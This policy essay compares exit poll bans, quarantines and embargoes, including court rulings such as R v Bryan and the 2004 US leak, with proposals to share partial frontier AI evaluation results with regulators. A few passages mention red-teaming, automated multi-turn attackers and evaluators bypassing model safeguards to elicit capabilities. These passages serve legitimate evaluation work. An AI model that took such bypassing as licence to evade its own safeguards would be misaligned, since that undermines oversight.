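# Embargoed Release of Partial AI Evaluation Results to Regulators: What Exit Poll Rules Can and Cannot Teach

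## Partial results, exit polls and frontier model evaluations

An exit poll is a survey of voters as they leave the polling place. News organisations use it to explain how an election went and, where the margin is wide, to project the winner. The first figures are available hours before voting ends, and many countries ban their publication until the polls close. In the United States, until late afternoon, the news organisations behind the main exit poll let only a few analysts see the early data, in a room without phones.

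Companies that build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time) also have partial results before testing is complete. Before a release, they run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Government institutes and independent organisations often run their own. Testing can last weeks, with some results available in the first days. Should a regulator receive these partial results early and in confidence while the public waits, much as a few isolated analysts receive exit poll data?

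A partial result is a figure that someone reports before the planned measurement is complete, such as a midday exit poll or the score from half a test suite. The two differ a good deal in what is missing from the figure and in the rules that could keep it confidential.

### How an exit poll fills up over the day

*Explaining Exit Polls*, a guide from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), describes the basic method. The pollster draws a sample of precincts, the smallest voting units, and posts at least one interviewer at each. The interviewer approaches departing voters at a fixed interval, such as every third or fifth voter, and hands each a questionnaire. The voter fills it in alone, folds it and drops it in a box. The questionnaire usually has fewer than 25 questions, covering the vote itself, attitudes, and characteristics such as age and education. Slightly less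 than half of voters agree to take part, so the pollster corrects for refusals using the gender, age and race that interviewers observe.

The sample at any one polling place is small. The research firm SSRS (2025), which now runs the main American poll, chose 30 precincts each in New Jersey, New York City and Virginia for the November 2025 elections, and aimed for at least 50 questionnaires per precinct. It sent no interviewers to California, where very few people vote in person on Election Day. Most Americans now vote in advance, as David Scott of the Associated Press points out in PBS News Hour Classroom's *Monitoring the midterms* (2026), so the poll now mixes methods. For the 2026 midterms, according to ABC News' *What you need to know about the Election Day Voter Poll* (2026), SSRS contacted likely voters shortly before Election Day by post, text, email and phone, went back to those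 who had not yet voted, and combined their answers with interviews outside polling places.

News organisations receive the data in waves. SSRS describes the schedule that Edison Research, which ran the national poll before SSRS, followed in 2022. The first wave contained all the interviews with early voters and those from the morning of Election Day. The next added the midday interviews, and the last, shortly before the polls closed, added those from the afternoon and evening.

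A midday figure therefore leaves out everyone who votes later, and those voters are not a random sample. Douglas Spencer and Zachary Markovitz watched 30 polling stations in three California counties during the 2008 presidential primary and saw arrivals peak in the early morning and the early evening, according to Washington Monthly's *When Do People Vote* (2012). A poll that stops at noon misses the second peak. *Does Time of Voting Affect Exit Poll Results*, a study of a tax referendum in Cleveland, found that different groups voted at different times and that reported support for the tax changed through the day as a result. This was one local vote on one tax, so the size of the shift may not apply elsewhere, but the mechanism is general, and AAPOR gives it as the reason for holding back exit poll data.

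Interviewing more morning voters does not correct for missing the later ones, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 40% of voters come before noon and 55% of them choose candidate A, while only 47% of the later 60% do. The morning poll puts A at 55%, but the true result is 0.4 × 55 + 0.6 × 47, or 50.2%. According to the SSRS table of sampling errors, going from 1,000 voters to 4,000 shrinks the margin of error on an even split from 4.1 points to 2.0. Four times as many morning interviews would therefore measure the morning vote more precisely but would not reduce the 4.8-point gap between the morning vote and the final result.

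Pollsters try to fill the gap before the day is over. In 2025 SSRS used turnout reports from its sampled precincts to revise its model of who was voting. Its *Modeling the 2025 Electorate and Weighting a Multimode Voter Poll* reports that these updates improved the estimates at the close of polls, particularly in New Jersey. Even the last wave is provisional, and CBS News (2026) noted at the top of its exit poll page on midterm night that the results would keep updating. The updating ends after officials have counted the votes and the pollster has reweighted the survey to match the count.

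### How testers evaluate a frontier model before release

An AI model goes through a series of tests, but no official count ever follows. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the UK government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), gives an early description of this testing. It starts with suites of tasks. In some, the model answers questions and another AI model grades the answers against rubrics written by experts. Others give the model tools and a multi-step job, such as finding a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. Slower methods include red teaming, in which specialists probe the model by hand, and studies of whether people do better at a task with the model than with an internet search.

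AISI arranged these in tiers. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. If they reveal something worrying, testers move on to one or two weeks of partly manual work and then, if the findings justify it, to in-depth examinations that can take several weeks. AISI presented the scheme as an ideal it was still developing. It also warned against making strong claims based on automated testing alone, so the results a regulator could get soonest are also the weakest evidence.

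Testers run many tasks repeatedly, since a model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives 95% confidence intervals for some of its results. In one set of tests, automated attackers try over several turns to persuade the model to give harmful help. OpenAI reports these scores by number of attacks, and the model passes after n attacks only if it has resisted all n. Scores after ten attacks and after a hundred therefore measure different things, even with the same model and attacker.

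Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's full ability through prompts, tools and computing time. AISI's methods included rewording prompts, training the model further on similar tasks, bypassing its safeguards, and scaffolding, which means wrapping the model in software that lets it browse the internet, manage files or check its own work. AISI said it had a long way to go before it could claim to bring out as much ability as a motivated outsider might.

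The model itself may be changing in the meantime. Developers save many versions of a model during training, called checkpoints. Anthropic says in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that its results come from the final snapshots unless it specifies otherwise. Its external evaluators, however, test different iterations, with or without harmlessness training, and their findings inform the decision to launch.

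The campaign ends in a report, which developers usually call a system card, and they sometimes revise the scores after publishing it. OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra card on 3 September 2026 and on 22 September revised its scores on HealthBench, a set of health tests, because the earlier runs were misconfigured. Published reports also tend to leave out how the tester got the score. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 100,000 public results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule were missing at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the score.

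### Three ways an evaluation result can be partial

A suite with tasks still to run is the closest case to a midday exit poll, and the missing results are sometimes predictable. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) used older models' results to predict most of the benchmark scores of newly released models from a handful of known ones. For eight models from early 2025, one known score left a median error of between 10% and 25% on the others. With ten known scores, the error fell to between 0.9% and 5.1%. This is encouraging for early readings, with two reservations. The method relies on older models, so it should do worst when a new model breaks the pattern, which is when a regulator would most want to know. The tasks that remain in a real campaign are also not a random selection. Under a scheme like AISI's, they are the slow ones that need a lot of expert work, just as the voters missing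 from a noon exit poll are disproportionately those who vote in the evening.

A result can also be partial when every task has run, because elicitation is still weak. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that no single score at one computing budget can capture what a frontier model can do, and recommends plotting success against the amount of text the model has processed. If the curve is still rising when the budget runs out, the score is only a lower bound on the model's ability. A flat curve is ambiguous, because the model may have reached its limit or the testers may have set it up badly. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by METR, an independent evaluator, in which elicitation affected results on certain tasks far more than the change from one model version to another did.

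Weak elicitation mostly makes a model look less able than it is, whereas a midday exit poll can err in either direction. AISI notes that evaluators can also overestimate a model's ability if they tune the prompts on the same tasks that later produce the score. So an alarming early score is already evidence of ability if it was honestly obtained, but a reassuring one may only mean that nobody has tried hard yet to elicit the ability.

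The remaining possibility is a thorough test of a checkpoint that is not the final model. Exit polls have no real counterpart, because voters are polled after casting their ballots and can't then change them. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that testers can often keep their task definitions, scoring procedures and evidence about unchanged parts of the system, but need new evidence for claims about the model's outputs once the tested build changes materially. Time pressure, however, favours testing before the final model is ready. AISI considered doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, which are available earlier and resemble the one due for release, but conceded that nobody had yet settled how close the resemblance must be.

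With a label, the recipient would at least know what the figure describes. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, requires a report to state which tested version was identical to the released one or, if none was, to say so and estimate the difference in capability. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) similarly includes the exact checkpoint in its checklist for a usable score, along with enough repeats to support the stated uncertainty. An early result could easily be partial in all three ways at once, covering half the tasks with light prompting on a three-week-old checkpoint.

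### Publication ban, quarantine and embargo

People use "embargo" loosely for three different restrictions on exit polls. A publication ban is a law that punishes making results public before a set time. A quarantine physically isolates the few people who see partial results. An embargo, strictly speaking, gives results to chosen recipients on condition that they do not share them before a set time or event.

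| Instrument | Whom it binds | Who is kept from knowing | For how long | What ends the silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publication ban | Everyone within reach of the law | The general public; pollsters and their clients may know | Usually until voting is over | The closing of the polls |
| Quarantine | The few people who hold the data | Everyone outside the room, including the analysts' own newsrooms | Some hours | A set time of day |
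| Embargo | Recipients who accepted the terms | Everyone who is not a recipient | As long as the agreement says | An agreed time or event |

Bans, embargoes and quarantines fail in different ways. A ban relies on the threat of punishment and doesn't stop the data from circulating privately. An embargo relies on a promise that any recipient can break. A quarantine needs neither threat nor promise while it lasts, which explains its appeal to American news organisations after exit poll data leaked in 2004, as TIME and others reported. They have used a quarantine since 2006, followed by an embargo. In 2026, by ABC News's account, no data from the early waves could come out before 5 p.m. Eastern time. Some findings on who was voting and what they cared about followed at about 5:45, and the full tables for each state could come out only after its polls had closed.

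Model testing takes weeks, so it can't be done in a sealed room. The closest equivalents AISI describes are administrative controls, such as named lists of staff with access, a need-to-know rule, and code names for each company and testing exercise. The realistic option for AI results is some form of embargo. Existing schemes already restrict who may know the results, though often without setting a release date. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, sorts results of biological safety tests into those for the public, those for trusted expert networks and those to keep private. Information moves to a wider group when there is high confidence that it will do no harm there, with no fixed date. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), on evaluators who work inside a developer, discusses an exit clause that could let the developer permanently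 block publication of the findings while still disclosing the purpose and dates of the work.

A larger difference is that election rules of this kind only keep results from the public. They do not require a pollster to give the midday wave to an election authority. The AI proposal combines an embargo with a duty to report results to a regulator. Each requirement needs its own defence, and one can accept either without the other. Current American practice partly provides for sharing information with the government. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, describes a June 2026 executive order that called for a framework giving the government access to developers' models for up to thirty days before release. Access to a model is not the same as receiving the developer's partial results, however. The Cato Institute (2026) objects that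 the framework is nominally voluntary and that the government's results stay unpublished.

No published proposal appears to compare early evaluation results with exit polls. GovAI's *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* recommended a voluntary pilot in which AI companies would share capability evaluations and data on their computing use with a government office. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) proposes that companies state before training what capability level they expect, so that others can check the forecast against later tests. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) comes closest to an embargo, describing a system in which high-risk organisations submit research results to an authority before publishing them. Its precedents are the US laws on nuclear weapons information and secret patents.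 Secrecy under those laws can last for decades, whereas exit poll secrecy ends the same evening, when the polls close. An embargo modelled on exit poll rules would need a similar event to end it. The obvious candidate is the model's release, but the developer chooses that date.

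## Laws that ban publishing results before polls close, and the court rulings on them

Exit poll bans differ in what they forbid, which determines who may still see the figures while voting continues. Some laws ban only publication, while others also apply to the survey itself. Canada for decades banned spreading actual election results early.

### The offence in six countries

In Britain, nobody may report how people say they voted until the polls have closed. Parliament created the offence in a schedule to the Representation of the People Act 2000, and it is now section 66A of the Representation of the People Act 1983. It applies to parliamentary elections and to local elections in England and Wales. Press Gazette called the provision wide-ranging because it covers single constituencies as well as the national result. *Section 66a, 1983 Representation of the People Act* (Pack) quotes the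 wording, which forbids publishing a statement about how people voted, or a forecast of the result, that is based on what voters said after voting. The ban also covers anything that "might reasonably be taken to" be based on such information, which includes a convincing fake exit poll.

The offence doesn't require a survey either. Pack warns in *Publishing exit polls in advance is banned* that the ban covers retweeting how someone voted. The maximum penalty is six months in prison or a fine at level 5, the top of the standard scale. *Exercise of franchise for PCC elections* lists the same ban and penalty for elections of police and crime commissioners.

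Germany's ban is narrower. Until voting ends at 6 p.m., Section 32(2) of the Federal Elections Act forbids publishing surveys that ask people how they voted. The research service of the Bundestag, the German parliament, notes that the ban covers only surveys of votes already cast, not forecasts. That includes postal votes, which people may cast weeks before election day. In a second paper, the service describes the ban as the only statutory limit on opinion polls in Germany. The maximum fine is €50,000.

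A French statute from 1977, since amended, bars anyone from publishing or commenting on any new election poll from the day before the vote until the last polling stations in metropolitan France close. Violators can be fined up to €75,000. A separate article of the electoral code forbids releasing partial or final results before those stations close. The poll ban used to last a week. OSCE/ODIHR, an intergovernmental body that observes elections, reports that it was shortened to 24 hours after a challenge based on freedom of expression, and that a similar challenge in Canada reduced that country's ban to polling day.

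Section 126A of India's Representation of the People Act 1951 forbids anyone to conduct an exit poll and publish its result during a period that the Election Commission announces. For a general election, the period runs from the start of voting on the first day until half an hour after the polls close in the last state. Offenders face up to two years in prison, a fine or both. Because Indians vote in phases, the 2024 ban lasted more than six weeks, from 19 April to 1 June. The ban is meant to keep voters in later phases from learning how the earlier ones went.

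New Zealand's Electoral Act 1993 goes furthest, making it an offence even to conduct an exit poll before voting ends, with a fine of up to NZ$20,000. Banning the collection of figures leaves none to leak or sell.

Canada's former section 329, which dealt with counted votes, barred anyone from transmitting one electoral district's results to the public in another district where polls were still open. Section 328 bans new election polls, including exit polls, on polling day.

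| Country | Forbidden act | When the ban ends | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Publishing statements or forecasts based on what voters said after voting | Close of the poll | Level 5 fine or six months in prison |
| Germany | Publishing surveys of votes already cast | 6 p.m. on election day | €50,000 |
| France | Publishing or commenting on any new election poll | Close of the last polling station in metropolitan France | €75,000 |
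| India | Conducting an exit poll and publishing its result | Half an hour after the last state's polls close | Two years in prison, a fine or both |
| New Zealand | Conducting a poll of people who have voted | Close of the poll | NZ$20,000 |
| Canada (until 2014) | Sending one district's results to the public in another that was still voting | Close of the polls in the receiving district | C$25,000 |

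All six laws apply to everyone, not just broadcasters and polling firms. This breadth mattered little in practice when few people could reach a mass audience, but it now means restricting everyone with a phone.

### How common the bans are

According to the South China Morning Post's *most countries restrict poll data*, a survey published in 2003 found that 59 countries allowed exit polls. Of these, 70% let the media publish results only after all polls had closed, 20% allowed earlier publication, and there was no information for the rest.

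The survey belongs to a series by two associations of pollsters and market researchers, WAPOR and ESOMAR. *Freedom to Conduct Opinion Polls* (Frankovic, Johnson and Stavrakantonaki, 2018) describes a later round that covered 133 countries. Pollsters conducted exit polls freely in about a third of those countries, and about a tenth banned them. In ten countries, the news media could never report the results. Most countries where exit polls took place limited where interviewers could stand and when results could be published.

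These figures don't show whether bans have spread since 2003, because the first count covered only countries that allowed exit polls and the second covered every country surveyed. Both counts rely mainly on answers from experts in each country, and the two associations campaign against restrictions on polling.

*Threats to Opinion Polling Around the World* (Frankovic and Jodice, 2024) reports that 46% of the 157 countries in the newest survey round had a blackout on ordinary opinion polls before elections, down from 60% in 2017. It found little change outside Latin America among countries in both rounds, so part of the fall may come from adding new countries. Thirteen countries had blackouts of two weeks or more. These blackouts restrict forecasts of an election that hasn't started, and a country can have one without banning exit polls, or the reverse. Germany has no blackout before election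 day but bans publishing exit polls until 6 p.m. Denmark regulates neither, according to its reply to a Dutch government questionnaire in Officiële Bekendmakingen, the official publications of the Netherlands.

### R v Bryan: equality or proof of harm

In *R. v. Bryan* (2007), the Supreme Court of Canada considered whether a state may hold back true election results for a few hours. Canada has six time zones, so voters in the west could learn the likely outcome before they voted. To prevent this, Parliament banned the transmission of results to districts that were still voting in 1938. In 1996 it also staggered voting hours so that polls across most of the country closed at nearly the same time. After that, only results from the Atlantic provinces, which had 32 of the 308 seats at the time of the judgment, could reach western voters before their polls closed. The ban delayed those results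 by one to three hours, depending on the region.

Paul Bryan announced before the November 2000 federal election that he would post the Atlantic results on his website. The Commissioner of Canada Elections warned him that this would be illegal. He posted them anyway, and a provincial court convicted him and fined him $1,000. A higher court overturned the conviction, the British Columbia Court of Appeal restored it, and the Supreme Court upheld it five to four.

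All sides agreed that the ban limited freedom of expression. Under the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, the government can still justify such a limit by meeting the test from an earlier case, *Oakes*. The limit must have a "pressing and substantial" aim and a rational connection to that aim. It must also restrict the right as little as reasonably possible, and its benefits must outweigh its harms.

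Justice Bastarache, who wrote the main opinion for the majority, identified the aim as informational equality, the principle that no voter should have general access to results that other voters lacked when they voted. The government added that public confidence in elections depends on this equality. The dissenting judges accepted the aim and agreed that the ban was rationally connected to it. That connection follows almost automatically from the aim, since voters who see results from elsewhere before voting have information that earlier voters lacked.

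The evidence was thin. The government relied on three sources:

- The Lortie Commission, a royal commission on electoral reform, had reported in 1991 that Canadians felt "very strongly" about the premature release of results.
- A political scientist, Robert MacDermid, extrapolated from American studies that early results might keep between 1% and 5% of voters at home.
- In a 2005 poll by Decima Research and Carleton University, 70% of respondents thought people should not be able to know other provinces' results before their own polls closed.

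None of this measured how early results had affected Canadian voters. Bastarache replied that measuring the effect was almost impossible because some form of the ban had existed since 1938, so he accepted "logic and reason", with some support from social science, as sufficient proof. Any effective ban, including an embargo on AI results, prevents the early releases that could show whether it is needed.

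Bastarache gave three answers to an objection Bryan's side could raise, that a determined westerner might telephone a friend in Halifax for the results. In the 2005 poll, at least 75% of respondents said they were unlikely to seek out the results. A law also need not work perfectly to be valid. Finally, he saw a difference in kind between a minority who look for results privately and a national broadcast that people would struggle to avoid. The word "general" in his definition of informational equality reflects this, since the principle tolerates some private knowledge as long as it doesn't become widespread.

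The Lortie Commission had considered less restrictive measures (uniform voting hours, a delayed count and two days of voting) but rejected them all as too disruptive. Parliament then chose to combine staggered hours with the ban. Bastarache thought the courts should defer to that choice because staggered hours alone would still let some voters know more than others.

The shortness of the delay mattered most in the final weighing. Bastarache wrote that the ban operated for two or three hours on one day and affected only late voters. Justice Fish, who also voted to uphold it, stressed that it postponed information rather than suppressing it, and for far less time than the 20-hour blackout on election advertising that the court had upheld in 2004. He argued that the delay was useful whether or not early results change votes, because it prevents an unfair influence if they do and removes the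 appearance of unfairness if they don't. This argument would justify almost any short delay, since no finding about voters' behaviour could count against it.

Justice Abella, writing for the four dissenters, demanded evidence of harm from this particular imbalance. With staggered voting hours, a western voter could learn at most 11% of the results, too few to reveal who would govern. Under cross-examination, MacDermid had agreed that none of his studies found an effect on turnout when voters knew some results but not the outcome. Abella gave more weight to this concession, while the majority relied on his later answer that voters might draw their own conclusions without a media forecast.

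She also used the government's other sources against it. The Lortie Commission had called the publication ban obsolete, proposed replacing it with staggered voting hours, and concluded that releasing the Atlantic results would not be a major problem. The 2005 poll had not explained staggered hours to respondents, so their answers showed that they generally valued fairness but showed little about their views on this ban. Among respondents the pollsters classed as "involved" citizens, 35% said they would try to find out the results despite the ban.

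She also rejected the argument that a brief delay does little harm. She wrote that news is valuable because it is immediate, and that many of the people waiting had already voted. The ban also caused problems for broadcasters whose signals crossed time zones, and it kept election results off the internet even for readers in Atlantic Canada, where the polls had closed. She cited *Thomson Newspapers*, a 1998 case in which the court had struck down a ban on publishing opinion polls in the last three days of a campaign.

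The dissent has the better of the argument over evidence. The majority could win without much evidence because it treated unequal knowledge among voters as a harm in itself, whether or not anyone changed their vote. Unfinished evaluations of an AI model offer no such shortcut. The people who would read the scores are not casting equal ballots in a common decision, so an early look by some of them does not wrong the others in the way that Bastarache described. A government that wanted to silence those scores would need a different reason, such as the danger of revealing how to misuse the model or the risk that an unreliable number would mislead people. Both are claims about consequences, and a court could fairly ask for the kind of proof that Abella found missing. (Experiments have since tested whether early results change votes, as a later section describes.)

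### Repeal in 2014

Fish had added that Parliament could change its mind, and seven years later it repealed section 329 through the Fair Elections Act of 2014. The 2015 federal election was the first without the ban. Parliament repealed it mainly because social media had made it impractical. During the 2011 election, Canadians openly discussed defying the ban on Twitter, and the chief electoral officer afterwards questioned whether anyone could still enforce it. In 2012 the government announced that it would scrap the ban, which it described as out of date.

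Stephen Harper was prime minister by then. As an opposition member in 1996, he had told the House of Commons that there was "precious little evidence" that results from elsewhere changed how people voted or whether they voted. Abella had quoted the speech in her dissent.

The repeal left in place section 328, which bans publishing a new election poll, including an exit poll, in a district on polling day before its polling stations close. A voter in Vancouver may therefore see the actual count from Newfoundland before voting, but not a new survey of how people in Vancouver have voted. Staggered voting hours limit how much early counts from the east can reveal, but an exit poll could indicate the local result while people are still deciding.

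### Leaks on social media and across borders

Authorities can enforce these laws only against publishers they can identify within their jurisdiction. On 30 August 2009, three German states held elections, and figures close to the later exit polls appeared on Twitter about an hour and a half before voting ended. German pollsters usually give early numbers in confidence to senior politicians and journalists, so many people could have been the source. The federal returning officer warned that a similar leak in the national election a month later might be grounds for challenging the result.

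Germany had in effect combined a publication ban with an informal embargo, and the embargo failed first. Once voters had seen the numbers, the fine of up to €50,000 could not undo the disclosure.

France has had trouble enforcing its ban on publishing early results when foreign media publish them. In the 2012 presidential election, most French polling stations closed at 6 p.m., but those in the largest cities stayed open until 8, and pollsters could make good estimates from the first counts in between. Belgian and Swiss media, which French voters can easily read, published such estimates. French Twitter users shared figures under the hashtag #RadioLondres, an allusion to wartime broadcasts to the Resistance, with code names for the candidates. Paris prosecutors opened an inquiry that included foreign outlets. France has since moved the earlier closing time for presidential elections to 7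 p.m., which halves the period in which counted votes can leak.

Leaks also make the available information less reliable. In a foreword to the Frankovic and colleagues report, WAPOR's president, Claire Durand, argues that rumours tend to replace scientific information where polls are banned. She was writing about blackouts before elections, but the point also applies to polling day. A reader who sees an anonymous figure at 5 p.m. can't tell whether it came from a pollster or a party, or was made up, and the pollster who knows the real figure is not allowed to correct it.

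The bans still have some use when results leak, because a figure on a Swiss website reaches fewer French voters than one on the evening news. The majority made this point in *Bryan*. Limited reach would help less with a ban on early AI results, because the main audience would be investors, rival developers and specialists, who have good reason to look for a leak and know how to read it.

### Private exit polls and the Brexit vote

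Some private clients get exit poll data by paying for it, without any leak. *The European Union Referendum (Conduct) Regulations 2016* (2016) extended the British ban in section 66A to the 2016 vote on leaving the European Union. The main broadcasters commissioned no joint exit poll that day. In 2018, however, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that hedge funds had hired polling firms to collect data from voters and had received results while the polls were still open. The pound rose in the hours before the count and fell sharply once the Leave victory became clear, so a fund with a reliable early figure could make a lot of money.

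Buying such a poll is not obviously illegal, because section 66A punishes publication, which it defines as making something available to the public at large or to any section of the public. A report for a single client under a confidentiality clause hardly fits that definition. If the same firm sold its figures to anyone who subscribed, a prosecutor could argue that the subscribers were a section of the public. The statute doesn't specify how many clients make up a section of the public.

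The gap follows from the purpose of the law. Legislators wanted to protect voters from influence and unequal knowledge, and a trader who quietly sells sterling influences no one's vote. The trader gains an advantage over others in the market, but election law was never meant to prevent that. Frankovic and colleagues criticise blackouts on ordinary polls because pollsters can still share results with clients, which makes access depend on the ability to pay. New Zealand avoids the problem by banning exit polling itself, but this leaves no exit poll to publish when voting ends.

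This gap would be serious for AI evaluations, because early results on a model that may or may not reach the market could move the share prices of its developer, suppliers and competitors. A law that only banned publication would leave the developer free to share the scores with selected investors or customers. Restricting private use would require either an embargo that names the permitted recipients and forbids them to trade on the results, or inside-information rules that already forbid such trading. An embargo could not ban the measurement itself, as New Zealand does, because a regulator wants the tests to happen.

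### What the laws take for granted

Exit poll bans depend on a poll closing time that the law fixes in advance and that neither pollsters nor parties can change. Even India's six-week ban has an announced end. An embargo that lasted until a model's release would have no fixed end, because the developer chooses the release date.

The bans are also usually brief, which was central to the reasoning in *Bryan*. Bastarache and Fish both judged the harm to free expression to be small, partly because the delay lasted only hours. A testing campaign takes weeks, and a delay that long would need a stronger justification, particularly if people were already using the product being tested.

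Finally, the public eventually gets the information. British broadcasters announce their exit poll at 10 p.m., as voting closes, and officials then publish a full count that anyone can check it against. Fish could therefore say that the Canadian law suppressed nothing. The same would be true of an embargo on AI results only if it required someone to publish them when it ended, including test results for a model that the developer had decided not to release.

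## How the United States quarantines exit poll data

American news organisations hold back exit poll data on election day, although no statute requires it. They developed this rule themselves over about 25 years, mostly by revising it after it failed.

### The 1980 call and the promise to Congress

On election night in 1980, NBC declared Ronald Reagan the winner at 8:15 p.m. Eastern time, almost three hours before the polls closed in California. By about 6:30, according to Time's *Press*, executives at all three networks had exchanged hunches and agreed that their exit polls pointed to a Reagan landslide. But ABC and CBS waited for votes from sample precincts before calling each state, and did not announce his victory until 9:52 and 10:33, after President Jimmy Carter had conceded.

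NBC's call was correct, so the complaints were about its timing. *Time* reported that Dianne Feinstein, then mayor of San Francisco, objected that the call had effectively ended the race three hours before California's polls closed. Californians were still voting for other offices, and the political scientist Michael Delli Carpini later found a small drop in turnout after the call. In 1984 all three networks again projected a Reagan victory while the West was voting. Billy Tauzin, chairman of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, recalled in the committee's *Election Night Coverage by the Networks* (2001) that congressional committees had held more than a dozen hearings on early calls during the 1980s.

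According to the Congressional Research Service's *Election Projections*, the First Amendment would prevent Congress from banning interviews with departing voters, and apparently from banning reports of the results. Some states tried to limit the interviews. Washington State banned polling within 300 feet of polling places in 1983, and the three networks and two newspapers sued, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *States enact polling laws*. The states' attempts failed, according to Time's *A Brief History of Exit Polling*.

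In January 1985 Congress settled for a promise from ABC, CBS and NBC not to project the winner in a state before its polls closed, but accounts of the exact terms differ. Benton's *Major TV News Networks Agree To Shield Early Exit Poll Data*, a news summary from 2012, describes a promise not to project a winner from exit polls, or characterise who is leading, while people in the state are still voting. The Los Angeles Times' *ABC, CBS Call Races Before Polls' Closing* (1988) gives a looser condition, that the "overwhelming majority" of polls had closed. Louis Boccardi, president of the Associated Press (AP), told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce in 2001 that it was a "substantial majority".

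The looser wording mattered wherever polling places closed at different times. In New Hampshire's 1988 primary, they closed between 6:30 and 8 p.m. At 6:57, Peter Jennings of ABC held his thumb and index finger close together and told viewers that George Bush would win by "just that". At 7, Dan Rather of CBS projected the winners in both parties. Both networks said they had kept the promise, since most polls had closed by 7. ABC put the share of polls closed by then at 87%, while NBC, which waited for the last polls to close, put it closer to 75%, the Los Angeles Times reported.

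Anchors could also hint at results early. Two hours before New York's polls closed in April 1988, Tom Brokaw of NBC announced that Michael Dukakis "may well be headed for victory in New York", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Exit polling*. A columnist in Time's *Election Day* objected to the arrangement because it kept from ordinary citizens what journalists and politicians already knew. He suspected that people feared exit polls because they were right rather than wrong.

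The promise applied state by state, so a network could still announce a new president while the West was voting. In 1996 nine western governors asked the networks to wait until polls closed. ABC, CBS, CNN and NBC replied that they would announce the winner once a candidate had the 270 electoral votes needed, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Governors ask networks to delay announcements until polls close* (1996). A single closing time for the whole country would have removed the problem. In 1987 the House passed a bill to set one for the continental states, but it never became law.

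At 7:53 p.m. on election night in 2000, AP projected that Al Gore would win Florida, while about 5% of the state's polling places were still open. AP had kept the promise as it understood it, but the projection was wrong, and AP withdrew it two hours later. The news organisations then tightened the rule. Terence Smith reported in *Media Miscalls* that David Westin, president of ABC News, told Congress his network would wait until "every one" of a state's polls had closed. AP made the same commitment. Westin also testified that ABC should have better protected the analysts who read the data from competitive pressure.

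### The 2004 leak

The promise restricted what the networks broadcast but not how widely the data circulated in their newsrooms. By 2004 they shared a single exit poll through the National Election Pool (NEP), a consortium of ABC, CBS, CNN, Fox, NBC and AP founded in 2003. Several dozen other news organisations subscribed. Edison Media Research and Mitofsky International conducted the poll, and their *Evaluation of Edison/Mitofsky Election System 2004* (2005) reports about 650 users on the computer system.

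Results began to reach members and subscribers in the early afternoon of 2 November and soon appeared on the web. At 3:15 p.m. Eastern time, the online magazine Slate posted figures for ten states, showing John Kerry one point ahead of George W. Bush in Ohio and Florida. By about 7:30 it had posted figures for 16 states and for the country as a whole, where Kerry led 51% to 48%. Slate argued that its readers should know as much as the anchors did. It cautioned that the numbers were not conclusive, but bloggers passed them on anyway. Andrew Kohut of the Pew Research Center told Time (2006) that from about 3 to 7 p.m. people widely believed Kerry was ahead, and that the leak sent the stock markets down. Bush won the national vote by about 2.5 points.

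The pollsters at first argued that midday numbers are incomplete and that untrained readers had misread them. The polling blog Mystery Pollster tested this defence against the figures Slate had posted. A one-point lead in Ohio was well within sampling error. But Kerry did better in the leaked polls than in the count nationally and in 15 of the 16 states, whereas random error would have favoured each candidate about equally often. The blog also disputed that only bloggers had been fooled, since reporters at serious outlets had drawn the same conclusion. It pointed out that giving figures to 500 or so journalists with phones and computers amounts to publishing them.

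The two firms already had doubts about the data. At 4:30 p.m. they held a conference call with the NEP members' decision teams, the groups that decide when to call a race, and warned of sizeable errors in nine states. They suspected that the poll overstated Kerry's vote in seven of these states and Bush's in two, because the exit polls differed so much from estimates based on pre-election surveys. The firms did not warn the subscribers, who later complained, and the firms admitted that this was a mistake. A separate programming error had overstated the share of women among voters in the early national figures. The firms corrected it before any member or subscriber used the results on air or in print, but they could not recall numbers that had already leaked. A regulator that receives early AI results may likewise not hear about faults found in them.

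### What the pollsters found in January 2005

The firms compared the exit poll with the official count in 1,460 precincts. On average, the poll overstated Kerry's margin over Bush by 6.5 points, the largest error in the five presidential elections since 1988. The next largest was 5.0 points in 1992, and the error in 2000 was 1.8 points. When the firms replaced the questionnaires with actual vote counts from the same precincts, their estimates were very good, so the error came from the interviewing of voters outside polling places rather than the choice of precincts.

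The firms concluded that Kerry voters were more willing to take part. About 53% of the voters selected had completed a questionnaire, and the firms calculated that rates of 56% among Kerry voters and 50% among Bush voters would explain the whole error. In a precinct with 500 voters for each candidate, those rates would produce 280 Kerry questionnaires and 250 Bush ones, a false Kerry lead of 5.7 points. That is close to the measured error, but the rates are hypothetical because nobody can observe how people who refuse a questionnaire voted.

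The other evidence fits this explanation. Even where interviewers were told to approach every voter, and so could not choose whom to ask, the poll overstated Kerry's margin by almost 4 points. Where they were supposed to approach every tenth voter, the error was 10.5 points, which suggests that some interviewers also picked people who looked approachable. The error was also larger where interviewers stood farther from the polling place. Those working inside got questionnaires from 59% of selected voters, with an error of 5.3 points, while those who had to stand more than 100 feet away got questionnaires from 43%, with an error of 12.3 points.

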